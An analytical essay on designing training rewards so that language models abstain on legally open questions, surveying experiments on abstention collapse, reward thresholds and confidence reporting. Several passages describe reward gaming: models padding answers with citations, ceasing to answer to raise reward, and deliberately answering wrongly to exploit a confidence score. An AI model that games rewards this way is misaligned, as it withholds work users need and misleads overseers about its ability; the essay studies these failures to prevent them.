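Fischl and Paul warn students against the "information dump", an answer that recites everything the student knows about an area of law without analysing the problem. A model can do the same with citations. Under the rubric for question C, an answer that names the two rulings in a list of thirty, with no explanation, earns 2 points, the same score as the answer that correctly explains the Northern ruling. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, a reward for citations, jargon and length was followed by a collapse in properly formatted answers, which suggests that giving points for citations alone is risky.

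One countermeasure is to make the points depend on each other, as Shi and colleagues do for ordered reasoning. An answer would earn all three points for a ruling if it named the ruling, stated the holding correctly and said where it binds, and none otherwise. A bare list would then score 0, but the answers that name both rulings or just one would also score 0, because neither says where the rulings bind. The model would lose the intermediate reward that makes partial credit useful for training.

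A weaker link, which counts a named ruling only when the answer also states its holding, avoids most of this. A bare list still scores 0, and the other three answers keep their scores of 10, 4 and 2. However, an answer now loses 2 points instead of 1 when the judge wrongly rejects a holding. A model could also pad its answer with accurate summaries of irrelevant cases. A small deduction for each ruling that doesn't affect the result would discourage padding, but a lawyer would first have to decide which rulings are irrelevant, and the model might omit a case the user needed to avoid the deduction.

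## Why rewards for abstaining spread to hard questions

A model that can't reliably calculate the $3,450 in question B can guess a total or decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores lower than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning abstain less well than the models they started from, even when they express uncertainty in their reasoning. Several groups have responded by penalising wrong answers, so that abstaining scores between a right answer and a wrong one. This three-way reward reduces wrong answers, but it also teaches models to abstain on determinate questions that they find hard.

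### The abstention threshold

Under a three-way reward, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if p > λ ÷ (1 + λ). The threshold is 20 per cent when λ is 0.25, 50 per cent when λ is 1 and 75 per cent when λ is 3.

Suppose λ is 1 and the model has a 40 per cent chance of getting question B right. Answering then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model does better by abstaining, although the ordinance permits exactly one figure. Suppose also that the answer keys come from decided cases, 60 per cent of which follow the North, and that the questions do not reveal the court. The four questions then compare as follows:

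| Question | Kind | Chance that the best single answer matches the key | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy, determinate | 98% | 0.96 | Answer |
| B | Harder, determinate | 40% | −0.20 | Abstain |
| C | Easy, open | 60% | 0.20 | Answer |
| D | Harder, open | 40% | −0.20 | Abstain |

(For D the best single answer is $0, which matches the 40 per cent of keys that follow the South. The $3,450 needs both a Northern key and correct arithmetic, so it matches only 24 per cent.)

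The model answers the easy questions and abstains on the harder ones, whether or not the law is settled. No single value of the penalty λ fixes this, because the model answers B only if λ is below 0.67 and abstains on C only if λ is above 1.5.

Confidence is somewhat related to openness, because conflicting keys lower the chance that any single answer is right. If a question's keys split evenly among three results, that chance would fall below the 50 per cent threshold. But a difficult calculation also lowers the chance, and the reward doesn't depend on which of the two caused the drop.

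A verifier that treats every non-answer as an abstention gives a score of 0 to both an honest "I can't work out the total" and the false claim that the ordinance doesn't settle the charge.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how far models respond to this kind of incentive. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" to the four options. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, and they varied the reward for abstaining, r. Under this scheme, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2.

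| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | 2B model: abstained | 2B model: correct | 4B model: abstained | 4B model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

Every exam question has a correct option, so all of these abstentions are on questions with an answer. Before training, and without the extra option, the 2-billion-parameter model got 46.8 per cent right. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would switch from always answering to always abstaining once the threshold passed that figure. The 2B model nearly did this between rewards of −0.25 and 0. It could partly tell them apart, because at a reward of 0 it still answered 21 per cent of the questions and got most of those right, or 15 per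 cent of all questions.

The trade-off was better for the 4B model, whose correct answers fell by 12.6 percentage points as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3, while its wrong answers fell from 39.3 to 10.3 per cent. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the jump from 7 to 78 per cent is far too large to be noise.

### Paying more for abstention where the model fails

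A fixed reward for abstaining ignores how hard each question is. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, treat this as a defect and adjust the reward using the group of answers that GRPO already collects. They first calculate the share of attempted answers that are right:

p̂ = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

Pan and colleagues value an abstention at 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. This is the expected loss that abstaining avoids, 1 − p̂, minus the expected gain it gives up, p̂. An abstention is worth 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

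This doesn't move the threshold, since abstaining still beats answering only when the model is right less than half the time, but it doubles the incentive on either side. At 40 per cent accuracy, answering is worth −0.2 and abstaining is worth 0.2, a gap of 0.4 instead of the 0.2 under the fixed reward.

Putting the new value directly into the reward raised the group's average on hard questions, which lowered the advantage of the rare correct answers. In a trial, accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages from the fixed +1, 0 and −1 rewards, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention.

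Suppose a group of eight responses to question B contains one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. Under the fixed reward, the right answer has an advantage of +1.98 and each abstention has +0.54, or 1.62 for the three together. Only one of the five attempted answers was right, so TIAR adds 0.6 to each abstention's advantage, which raises their total to 3.42, well above the right answer's 1.98. TIAR therefore pushes the model more strongly towards abstaining because the arithmetic is hard for it.

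On question C, the adjustment can have the opposite effect. If the key follows the North and the model gives $150 whenever it answers, p̂ is 1 and TIAR subtracts 1 from the reward for each abstention. TIAR then trains the model most strongly against abstaining on an open question, because the model has learned to predict the key.

Pan and colleagues trained on 656 factual questions, all with reference answers, and tested on a benchmark that includes false premises and questions with no known answer. Compared with the fixed reward, TIAR improved abstention F1 on 17 of 31 test sets, barely more than half, and left average accuracy almost unchanged (72.6 against 72.7 per cent). Each result comes from a single training run. Even so, training a model to abstain on questions it fails may help somewhat with questions that have no answer. The drawback for law is that this training treats both kinds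 of question as the same.

### Models that abstain on every question

The threshold assumes a model that chooses the better option on each question, but training can produce much more abstention than that. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with reference answers, with the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1. With 64 questions per update, the model quickly reached 100 per cent abstention. Every response then earned 0, so rewards did not vary within any group and learning stopped.

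Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Reducing the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 0.1 would leave these advantages unchanged. Rewarding abstentions more than wrong answers, by any amount, therefore pushes the model towards abstaining before it has found the right answers.

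The collapse was not always complete. In their main comparison, the same reward produced these results on Natural Questions:

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
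| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

The second row for each model is the useful comparison. The Llama model could learn to answer 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly, but with the three-way reward it answered only 34.9 per cent correctly. At least some of this 21-point gap comes from questions that the model abstained on but could have learned to answer.

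Training also increased abstention on tasks outside the training set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a test of varied reasoning problems, the Llama model's abstentions rose from 2.1 to 28.1 per cent and its accuracy fell from 64.3 to 53.4 per cent. On GSM8K, a test of easier school mathematics, abstentions rose from 0.5 to 3.0 per cent and accuracy improved slightly. This is worrying for law, because a model trained to abstain on obscure facts might also abstain on long but determinate calculations.

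Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, gives a reward of 1 for abstaining if no answer in the group is right and −1 if any is. To avoid an early collapse, they first train on half the questions with the plain reward of 1 or 0, under which a group of only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model. The Llama model then answered 42.7 per cent of questions correctly, abstained on 40.6 per cent and was wrong on 16.7 per cent, a clear improvement on the fixed reward.

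KARL still uses failed attempts to define which questions the model should abstain on. If the model had a 40 per cent chance of answering question B correctly, all eight attempts would fail only 1.7 per cent of the time, so KARL would nearly always discourage abstention. If the chance were 5 per cent, all eight would fail 66 per cent of the time, and KARL would usually reward abstention, even though the ordinance is equally clear in both cases.

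### Why the pull towards the original model fades

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, GRPO's limit on drift from the original model does not prevent the trained model from ceasing to answer, even if the original model answered most questions.

They split a response into two steps. The model first decides whether to answer, with probability a, and then writes the answer or the refusal. Training adjusts a through its log-odds, v = ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which can take any value. Two forces act on v for each question:

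- push from the reward = a(1 − a) × [p − λ(1 − p)]
- pull towards the original model = −β × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀)

Here β is the strength of the pull and v₀ is the original model's log-odds. The bracket in the first line is the average reward for answering, so it pushes upward on questions above the threshold and downward on those below it.

Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 per cent of the time, and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1 per cent of the time. So as the model stops answering, the reward's push toward abstaining and the pull back toward answering both weaken.

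For example, suppose λ is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82 per cent, and the model gets a question right 20 per cent of the time. The average reward for answering is then −3.4. If β is 0.001 and the probability of answering has fallen from 88 to 0.1 per cent, the log-odds have moved by 8.9 and the upward pull is 0.0089 before the shared factor. The downward push is about 380 times as strong.

That explains why a hard question stays silent, but not why easy questions would go silent too. On a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time, answering earns 0.45 on average and the push is upward. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own separate v, the model would end up close to the threshold rule. Their collapse requires all of the following:

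- Answering every question loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below λ ÷ (1 + λ).
- The questions share a bounded readout. The same few parameters turn a confidence signal with a limited range into the decision to answer, so an adjustment made for one question affects the others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each question in half the training set and a 20 per cent chance on each question in the other half. If λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4.5, answering everything scores an average of −1.475 per question. The best policy is to answer the first half and abstain on the second. In Che and colleagues' simulation with these numbers, the model ended up answering nothing, even when its confidence signal was good enough for the best policy to answer 46.9 per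 cent of questions. With λ at 1, answering everything gains points on average, and the model did not end up abstaining on everything.

The training reward would rise, because an abstention earns 0 and a model that loses points by answering improves its average by abstaining. The points it still loses shrink roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ training time. The model can eventually recover, because it slowly learns to favour the questions it gets right, but this may take far longer than anyone trains.

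The condition on average losses also fits the experiments by Gao and Jha. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the models' average reward before training and their abstention rates were:

| Model and test | Average reward before training | Abstained before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | −0.215 | 32.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 8B, Natural Questions | −0.166 | 6.0% | 53.6% |
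| 2B model, MedMCQA | −0.038 | 6.6% | 78% |
| 4B model, MedMCQA | 0.381 | 7.3% | 16% |

The three models whose starting scores were below zero ended up abstaining on more than half the questions, while the one that started above zero did not. Four runs from two studies are weak evidence, and the 2B model abstained more than expected from its starting score.

Legal calculation can easily meet this condition. In Dou and colleagues' benchmark, no trained model reached 10 per cent accuracy on the hard tax amounts. With λ at 1, a model that answered all of those questions would have an average reward below −0.8. At 10 per cent accuracy, answering would score better than abstaining only if λ were below 0.11, and such a small penalty would do little to discourage wrong answers.

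### How normalisation can erase the penalty

GRPO also removes the effect of the chosen penalty, λ, when answers become rarer than about one per group. The typical group that still provides a training signal then has one answer and seven abstentions. If that answer is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 4.5, 1 or 0.25. If it is right, its advantage is always +2.65, so the model trains as if λ were 1.

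The threshold therefore moves to 50 per cent, whatever the designer intended. With a penalty λ of 4.5, the designer wanted the model to answer only when its chance of being right was above 82 per cent, but it now also learns to answer when that chance is between 50 and 82 per cent. Che and colleagues checked this for penalties from 1 to 9. By the same arithmetic, penalties below 1 cause false abstention (abstaining on a determinate question). A designer who chose 0.25 to protect hard questions wanted the model to answer whenever its chance of being right was above 20 per cent, but once answers are rare, a 40 per cent chance on question B pushes the model towards abstaining.

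Normalisation does not change the threshold while answers are still common, but it speeds up the collapse, so the loss shrinks as 1/time² instead of 1/time. Dr. GRPO, which omits this normalisation, keeps the penalty at its chosen size but can still collapse under the same conditions.

Resampling, which Heydari and Leowald propose for groups that fail, doesn't solve the problem either. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups whose rewards are all equal and sampling again doesn't change the average update the reward produces per sampled response, so the model still moves towards abstaining, but in fewer, larger steps.

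### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues first trained only the small component that controls whether the language model answers, leaving the model itself unchanged. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which normalisation changes its behaviour fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted factor of about 4. Below that rate, changing the penalty made no difference.

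The researchers then trained whole models on short factual questions. Their estimator, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these runs test the fading pull and not the erased penalty. Each response had to start with a symbol for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers read the probability of answering directly. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points.

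In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, measured on 500 easy questions outside the training set. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

A control run by Che and colleagues showed that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the pull towards the original model, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed run, the gradient from the reward was 0 and the gradient from the pull towards the original model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the gradient from the reward in the control run was 108.

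The 7-billion-parameter model, run only once, started out more cautious. Given the option to abstain, it answered just 51 per cent of the questions it could answer. Within ten updates it still came to abstain on almost every question, and it continued to do so for about 6,000 more. It recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900, with a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65, so many easy questions remained affected.

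The control makes this strong evidence that the mechanism is real, but it is less clear how often it would occur in practice. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition, used one family of models, and did not test refusals in ordinary prose. They point out that other groups have used three-way rewards with λ at 1 without a runaway collapse, possibly because those training sets contained enough questions that the models could answer. A legal model usually reasons at length before it concludes, so it would abstain well after the first word.

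### A legal model that stopped answering

Of these experiments, only Sahoo and Shenk's used legal questions, and its reward did not include abstention. The reward for their model, Qwen3-8B, weighted citations at 1.0, legal jargon at 0.7 and length at 0.3. The test questions came from 16 tasks on subjects such as jurisdiction, evidence and contract clauses.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
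|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy rose on the questions the model did answer, which suggests that it had not lost its legal ability, but this accuracy is based on about 35 answers and has a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 79 per cent. On a separate set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2 to 20 per cent, but the second figure is based on only five answers, one of which was right.

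Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, including one set of jurisdiction questions where it dropped from 0.85 to 0.10, so difficulty doesn't explain the collapse. A correct answer earned the model no extra reward on any of these tasks.

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that not answering is the best response to such a reward. The proof assumes that a response can contain just as many citations and as much jargon with or without an answer line. Under that assumption, two equally long responses earn the same reward even if only one includes an answer. A non-answer earns more only when it is long and the answer is short. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

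The length limit probably made the difference. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but responses had to stop at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the instructions told the model to put its answer last. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. A response that reached the limit would have its answer cut off. Sahoo and Shenk have not tested the trained model with a higher limit, which would show whether it had also learned to avoid committing itself.

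Their citation check also missed the problem. It tested only whether a case name or reference had a plausible form, and all 12 case names they extracted passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk's earlier abstract called 89.3 per cent of the citations structurally implausible. According to the full paper, the underlying score counted every response without a citation as a failure, so the 89.3 per cent figure is not a rate of invented citations.

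The experiment is good evidence that a legal reward that doesn't depend on the result can produce non-answers even if it gives no credit for them. It didn't test a verifier that checks the result and gives credit for abstaining. Every question had a yes-or-no key, so the experiment also can't show whether a model would learn to separate open questions from determinate ones. It used one model, one set of weights and one training run.

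A three-way score could even have hidden the damage. With training, the model's right answers fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent of the questions, and its wrong answers from 40 to 3.7 per cent. With λ at 1, its average score would fall only from 0.10 to 0.035. With λ at 2, it would rise from −0.30 to about 0, even though the model was leaving almost nine questions in ten unanswered.

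## How to reward abstention only where the law is open

The rewards in those experiments gave one score to every response without an answer. A verifier can check "the law is open" against a label, but it cannot check "I can't work out the total". The central remedy is therefore to score them separately:

| Response | Determinate question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Right definite answer | +1 | Not possible |
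| Any other definite answer | −1 | −1 |
| "The law is open" | −1 | +1 |
| "I cannot tell" | 0 | 0 |

A single answer to an open question loses a point because it presents one reading as settled law. The scheme depends on accurate labels and has not been tested in law.

Suppose the model knows which questions are open, and its chances of solving A and B are still 98 and 40 per cent. The average rewards are then:

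| Question | Definite answer | "The law is open" | "I cannot tell" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | −1 | 0 | Answer |
| B | −0.20 | −1 | 0 | "I cannot tell" |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | "The law is open" |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | "The law is open" |

The model now treats C and D alike, however much arithmetic they take. It still declines to answer B, which is a false abstention, but it no longer gains anything by claiming that the ordinance leaves the question open. Suppose a group of eight responses to B contains two right totals, three wrong ones, one false claim that the law is open and two admissions of uncertainty. The false claim gets an advantage of −0.90, the same as a wrong total, while each admission gets +0.30. If the verifier gave both kinds of non-answer 0, all three non-answers would get +0.16.

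The labels also let a designer set two penalties. No single penalty for every wrong answer could make the model answer B and abstain on C. With two, the verifier can deduct 0.5 for a wrong total on a determinate question and 1 for a single answer to an open one. Answering B then earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average, so the model attempts it, and C is unaffected. The lower penalty also leads to more wrong totals.

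### When guessing "open" pays

The table assumes that the model can recognise an open question. Suppose instead that it can see only that a question is hard. A share r of the hard questions are open, and the model solves the determinate ones with probability p. With penalties of 1, the average rewards are:

- definite answer: 2p(1 − r) − 1
- "the law is open": 2r − 1
- "I cannot tell": 0

Claiming that the law is open beats answering if r > p ÷ (1 + p), and it beats "I cannot tell" if r > ½. With p at 0.4, the first threshold is 29 per cent:

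| Share of hard questions that are open | Definite answer | "The law is open" | "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.36 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.52 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.68 | 0.20 | 0 |

The lower threshold matters if the model seldom writes "I cannot tell", because GRPO compares only the responses the model produces. If a group contains only answers and claims that the law is open, the neutral reward for "I cannot tell" can't move the model away from either.

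The share of open questions can look safe across the whole training set even when it is too high among the hard questions. Suppose a third of the questions are hard, and that 70 per cent of the hard ones and 10 per cent of the easy ones are open. Only 30 per cent of all questions are then open, but a model that answers "open" to every hard question earns an average of 0.4 on them without knowing any law. This could easily happen if the open questions came from long appeal judgments and the determinate ones from simple fee tables.

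The share of open questions therefore has to be similar at every level of difficulty, and below one half. For determinate questions, difficulty is how often the model fails. To measure the difficulty of an open question, a designer can first specify which interpretation to use. Adding "Assume that a scooter is a vehicle" to question D makes it the same calculation as B, so the failure rate on that version measures only the difficulty of the arithmetic. A set with only A and D would teach the model to treat hard questions as open, so the set also needs plenty of questions like B and C.

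A larger penalty for false claims would also discourage guessing but, as with invented conflicts, it would stop the model from reporting some real gaps in the law.

### Matched pairs

Balancing difficulty still leaves other cues, such as topic or length. Matched pairs remove most of them by changing a single fact or ruling that settles the question. Suppose someone leaves an electric scooter for three nights in a park in the East, a third region. The question could come in these versions:

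| What the question adds | Right response |
|---|---|
| No court in the East has ruled on electric scooters | The law is open: $150 or $0 |
| The East's appeal court has held that they are vehicles | $150 |
| The South's appeal court has held that they are not vehicles, and no court in the East has ruled | The law is open: $150 or $0 |

A model that ignores the added sentence gives the same response to the first two versions. Responding "open" to both earns +1 and −1, and responding "$150" to both earns −1 and +1, so the total is 0 either way. A model that uses the sentence earns 2. The third version detects a model that has learned to treat any mention of a ruling as settling the matter.

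If the test contains only pairs, exactly half the questions are open, and blindly claiming that the law is open scores the same as answering "I cannot tell". Adding some determinate questions would make the blind claim score lower.

The labels already contain much of what a lawyer needs to write such pairs. The label for question C lists the events that would require a new check, and the lawyer can write a settled twin by supposing that a supreme court ruling or an amendment on that list has happened. An encoding can also produce pairs. In the simplified income tax from *CUTECat*, a household with three children and an income of $10,000 falls under two conflicting articles. With one more dollar of income, only the 15 per cent rate applies.

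Some evidence from mathematics suggests that models can learn from contrasts of this kind. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems to train simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of five reasoning models. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers identified unsolvable problems with more than 80 per cent accuracy, yet the models abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of them. The models often carried the relevant information without acting on it, so a reward for abstaining would have had an existing signal to reinforce. However, these problems were unsolvable because of defects such as a deleted condition. It is unknown whether models carry a comparable signal for unsettled law.

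### Reasons for the verdict

A verifier can also reduce the reward for a lucky guess by requiring a reason. Suppose a true claim that the law is open earns 0.3, and a correct account of where it is open and which readings remain earns another 0.7. A false claim still loses 1. If r is the probability that the claim is true, a model that can't give the account gains from the claim only when r is above about 77 per cent, because 0.3r has to exceed 1 − r. The threshold stays at 50 per cent for a model that can.

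The weights come from Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model mainly on mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on a mix of roughly 30 per cent unanswerable and 70 per cent answerable questions from paired data. Apart from a point for correct format, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
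|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right reason | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong reason | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model judged whether the reason matched a reference explanation. Under this reward, "I don't know" works like a claim that the question is unanswerable, because it loses a point whenever the question has an answer, while a wrong answer loses nothing. If the answering model solves 40 per cent of the answerable questions, abstaining scores better on average than answering once the model is 58 per cent sure that a question is unanswerable and can say why, or 82 per cent sure if it can't.

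Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Without the penalty for false abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
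| Without the reward for reasons | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The penalty for false abstention cut the share of answerable questions on which the model wrongly abstained from 36.2 to 20.4 per cent. The reward for reasons had a smaller effect, raising the share of correct explanations by about 5 points. The earlier fine-tuning accounts for much of the rest, since a model trained without that stage gave the right reason only 8.5 per cent of the time.

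Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. In the more demanding comparison with the second row, adding unanswerable questions to the training cut right answers from 67.5 to 57.2 per cent and wrong ones from 32.0 to 22.4 per cent. About half of the extra abstentions therefore replaced answers that would have been right.

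The questions lack a condition, rest on a false premise or ask for something nobody knows. Questions with an unclear meaning are deliberately excluded. A question about scooters would fit none of these types well, because its wording is clear and its facts are complete, but two answers are still permissible.

A model's reasons for abstaining also need their own score in testing. When Liu and colleagues intervened during Qwen3-14B's reasoning to encourage abstention, it abstained on 78.2 per cent of the unsolvable problems, up from 54.2. It gave the correct reason on only 69.0 per cent of these problems, so more than a tenth of its abstentions lacked the correct reason.

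In law, rewarding reasons can make the score depend again on how difficult the question is. If full marks on question D require the figure of $3,450, a model that correctly finds the split between the courts but can't calculate the figure loses reward. The verifier should therefore give most of the 0.7 for naming the undefined term and both readings, and score the amounts separately.

### Models that learn to fall back

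The collapse described by Che and colleagues could still occur under the two-verdict scheme, because "I cannot tell" remains a safe choice that earns 0. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a setup where a success earns 1, a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earns c, and an error earns 0. With c at 0.4, ordinary training drove a 1.7-billion-parameter model to abstain on every training problem. The paper changes the training objective to prevent this.

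Their replacement works with logarithms of the probabilities on each question:

objective = (1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

As the probability of success approaches 0, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to find right answers doesn't fade even when the model has almost stopped answering. By the end of training with c at 0.4, the same model answered 21 per cent of the problems correctly and left 58 per cent unanswered.

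One 4-billion-parameter model learned five levels of caution, selected by a sentence at the end of each problem. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with the setting that always attempts an answer. But every AIME problem has exactly one answer, so all of the model's many abstentions were false in the sense that matters for law.

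This follows from the objective. If the model can't improve on a question it solves with probability p, the objective is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p), or always if p is at least c. That rate depends only on p and c, not on whether the law is open. On question B, where p is 0.4 and c is 0.8, the model would answer a third of the time and fall back otherwise.

Arora and colleagues also tested the model on 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions from fields such as medicine, history and ethics. Its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. Caution learned on solvable mathematics therefore carried over to questions with missing context, false premises or no known answer. But they acknowledge that the model also abstains on answerable questions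 that it can't solve, so a user can't infer from its "I don't know" whether the law is open.

### Confidence reports

Che and colleagues propose a different repair, which takes abstention out of training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys the model then sets a threshold below which users see an abstention instead of the answer. During training, the score is:

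score = α × y + 1 − (y − confidence)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which rewards accurate reports. If the model has a 40 per cent chance of being right on question B, reporting 0.4 earns an average of 0.76 from that part of the score, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.51.

A large enough weight α on correctness keeps a model from earning more by answering wrongly on purpose. With α at 0, a model that deliberately answers B wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.76. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 always rewards better accuracy. With α at 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 and the deliberate error still earns 1.

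They tested this with α set to 2 on short factual questions, using the same mix of easy and hard questions that had made models stop answering. In three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage (the share of questions with confidence above the threshold) rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98 per cent coverage and 94 per cent accuracy. But the confidence came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

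Arora and colleagues found that a confidence report worked less well than their own method. Their comparison model used a weight equivalent to α = 1, and on AIME its accuracy peaked early and then declined while its Brier score generally improved. This fits Che and colleagues' analysis, in which a weight of exactly 1 gives a model almost no incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. A fairer comparison would use a higher weight, but neither group has run one.

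One number isn't enough for a legal question, because low confidence could again mean either a difficult sum or an open question. An obvious extension is to ask for two: the chance that the law is open, scored against the label, and the chance that the answer is right if the law is settled, scored only on determinate questions. The payoffs from the start of this section then choose the response at the time of use:

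| Question | Reported chance that the law is open | Reported chance of being right if it is settled | Response shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98% | $150 |
| B | 5% | 40% | The law is settled, but the total is uncertain |
| C | 90% | 98% | The law is open |
| D | 90% | 40% | The law is open |

The invented figures for B and D differ only in the first report, and a single confidence score would lose that difference. A lawyer who wants a rough total for B could lower the threshold for answering without retraining the model or changing its report on how open the law is. Nobody has yet trained a model to give a pair of reports like this on legal questions.

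### When the right authority is missing

Two tests on American law measure both errors that these rewards try to balance. The false-abstention rate is the share of determinate questions on which a model gives no definite answer. The wrong-commitment rate is the share of questions on which it presents a single answer as settled when that answer is wrong or the law is open. A model can easily reduce the first rate to zero by always answering, or the second by never answering.

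Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, adapted the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings the court cited it for. In 1,670 of the items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, and he added a sixth option, "none of these", to all of them. He tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. Some of the results, in per cent:

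| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1 | 26.2 | 63.9 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0 | 9.5 | 73.6 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5 | 1.8 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8 | 4.2 | 78.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1 | 2.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6 | 2.1 | 50.1 |

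The generative models picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of the items that had no right one. Jev was the most cautious model at 30 per cent, but it also answered "none" about a quarter of the time when there was a right holding. The two other decision models in the table have almost the same accuracy but make quite different errors, which is a good reason to report both error rates.

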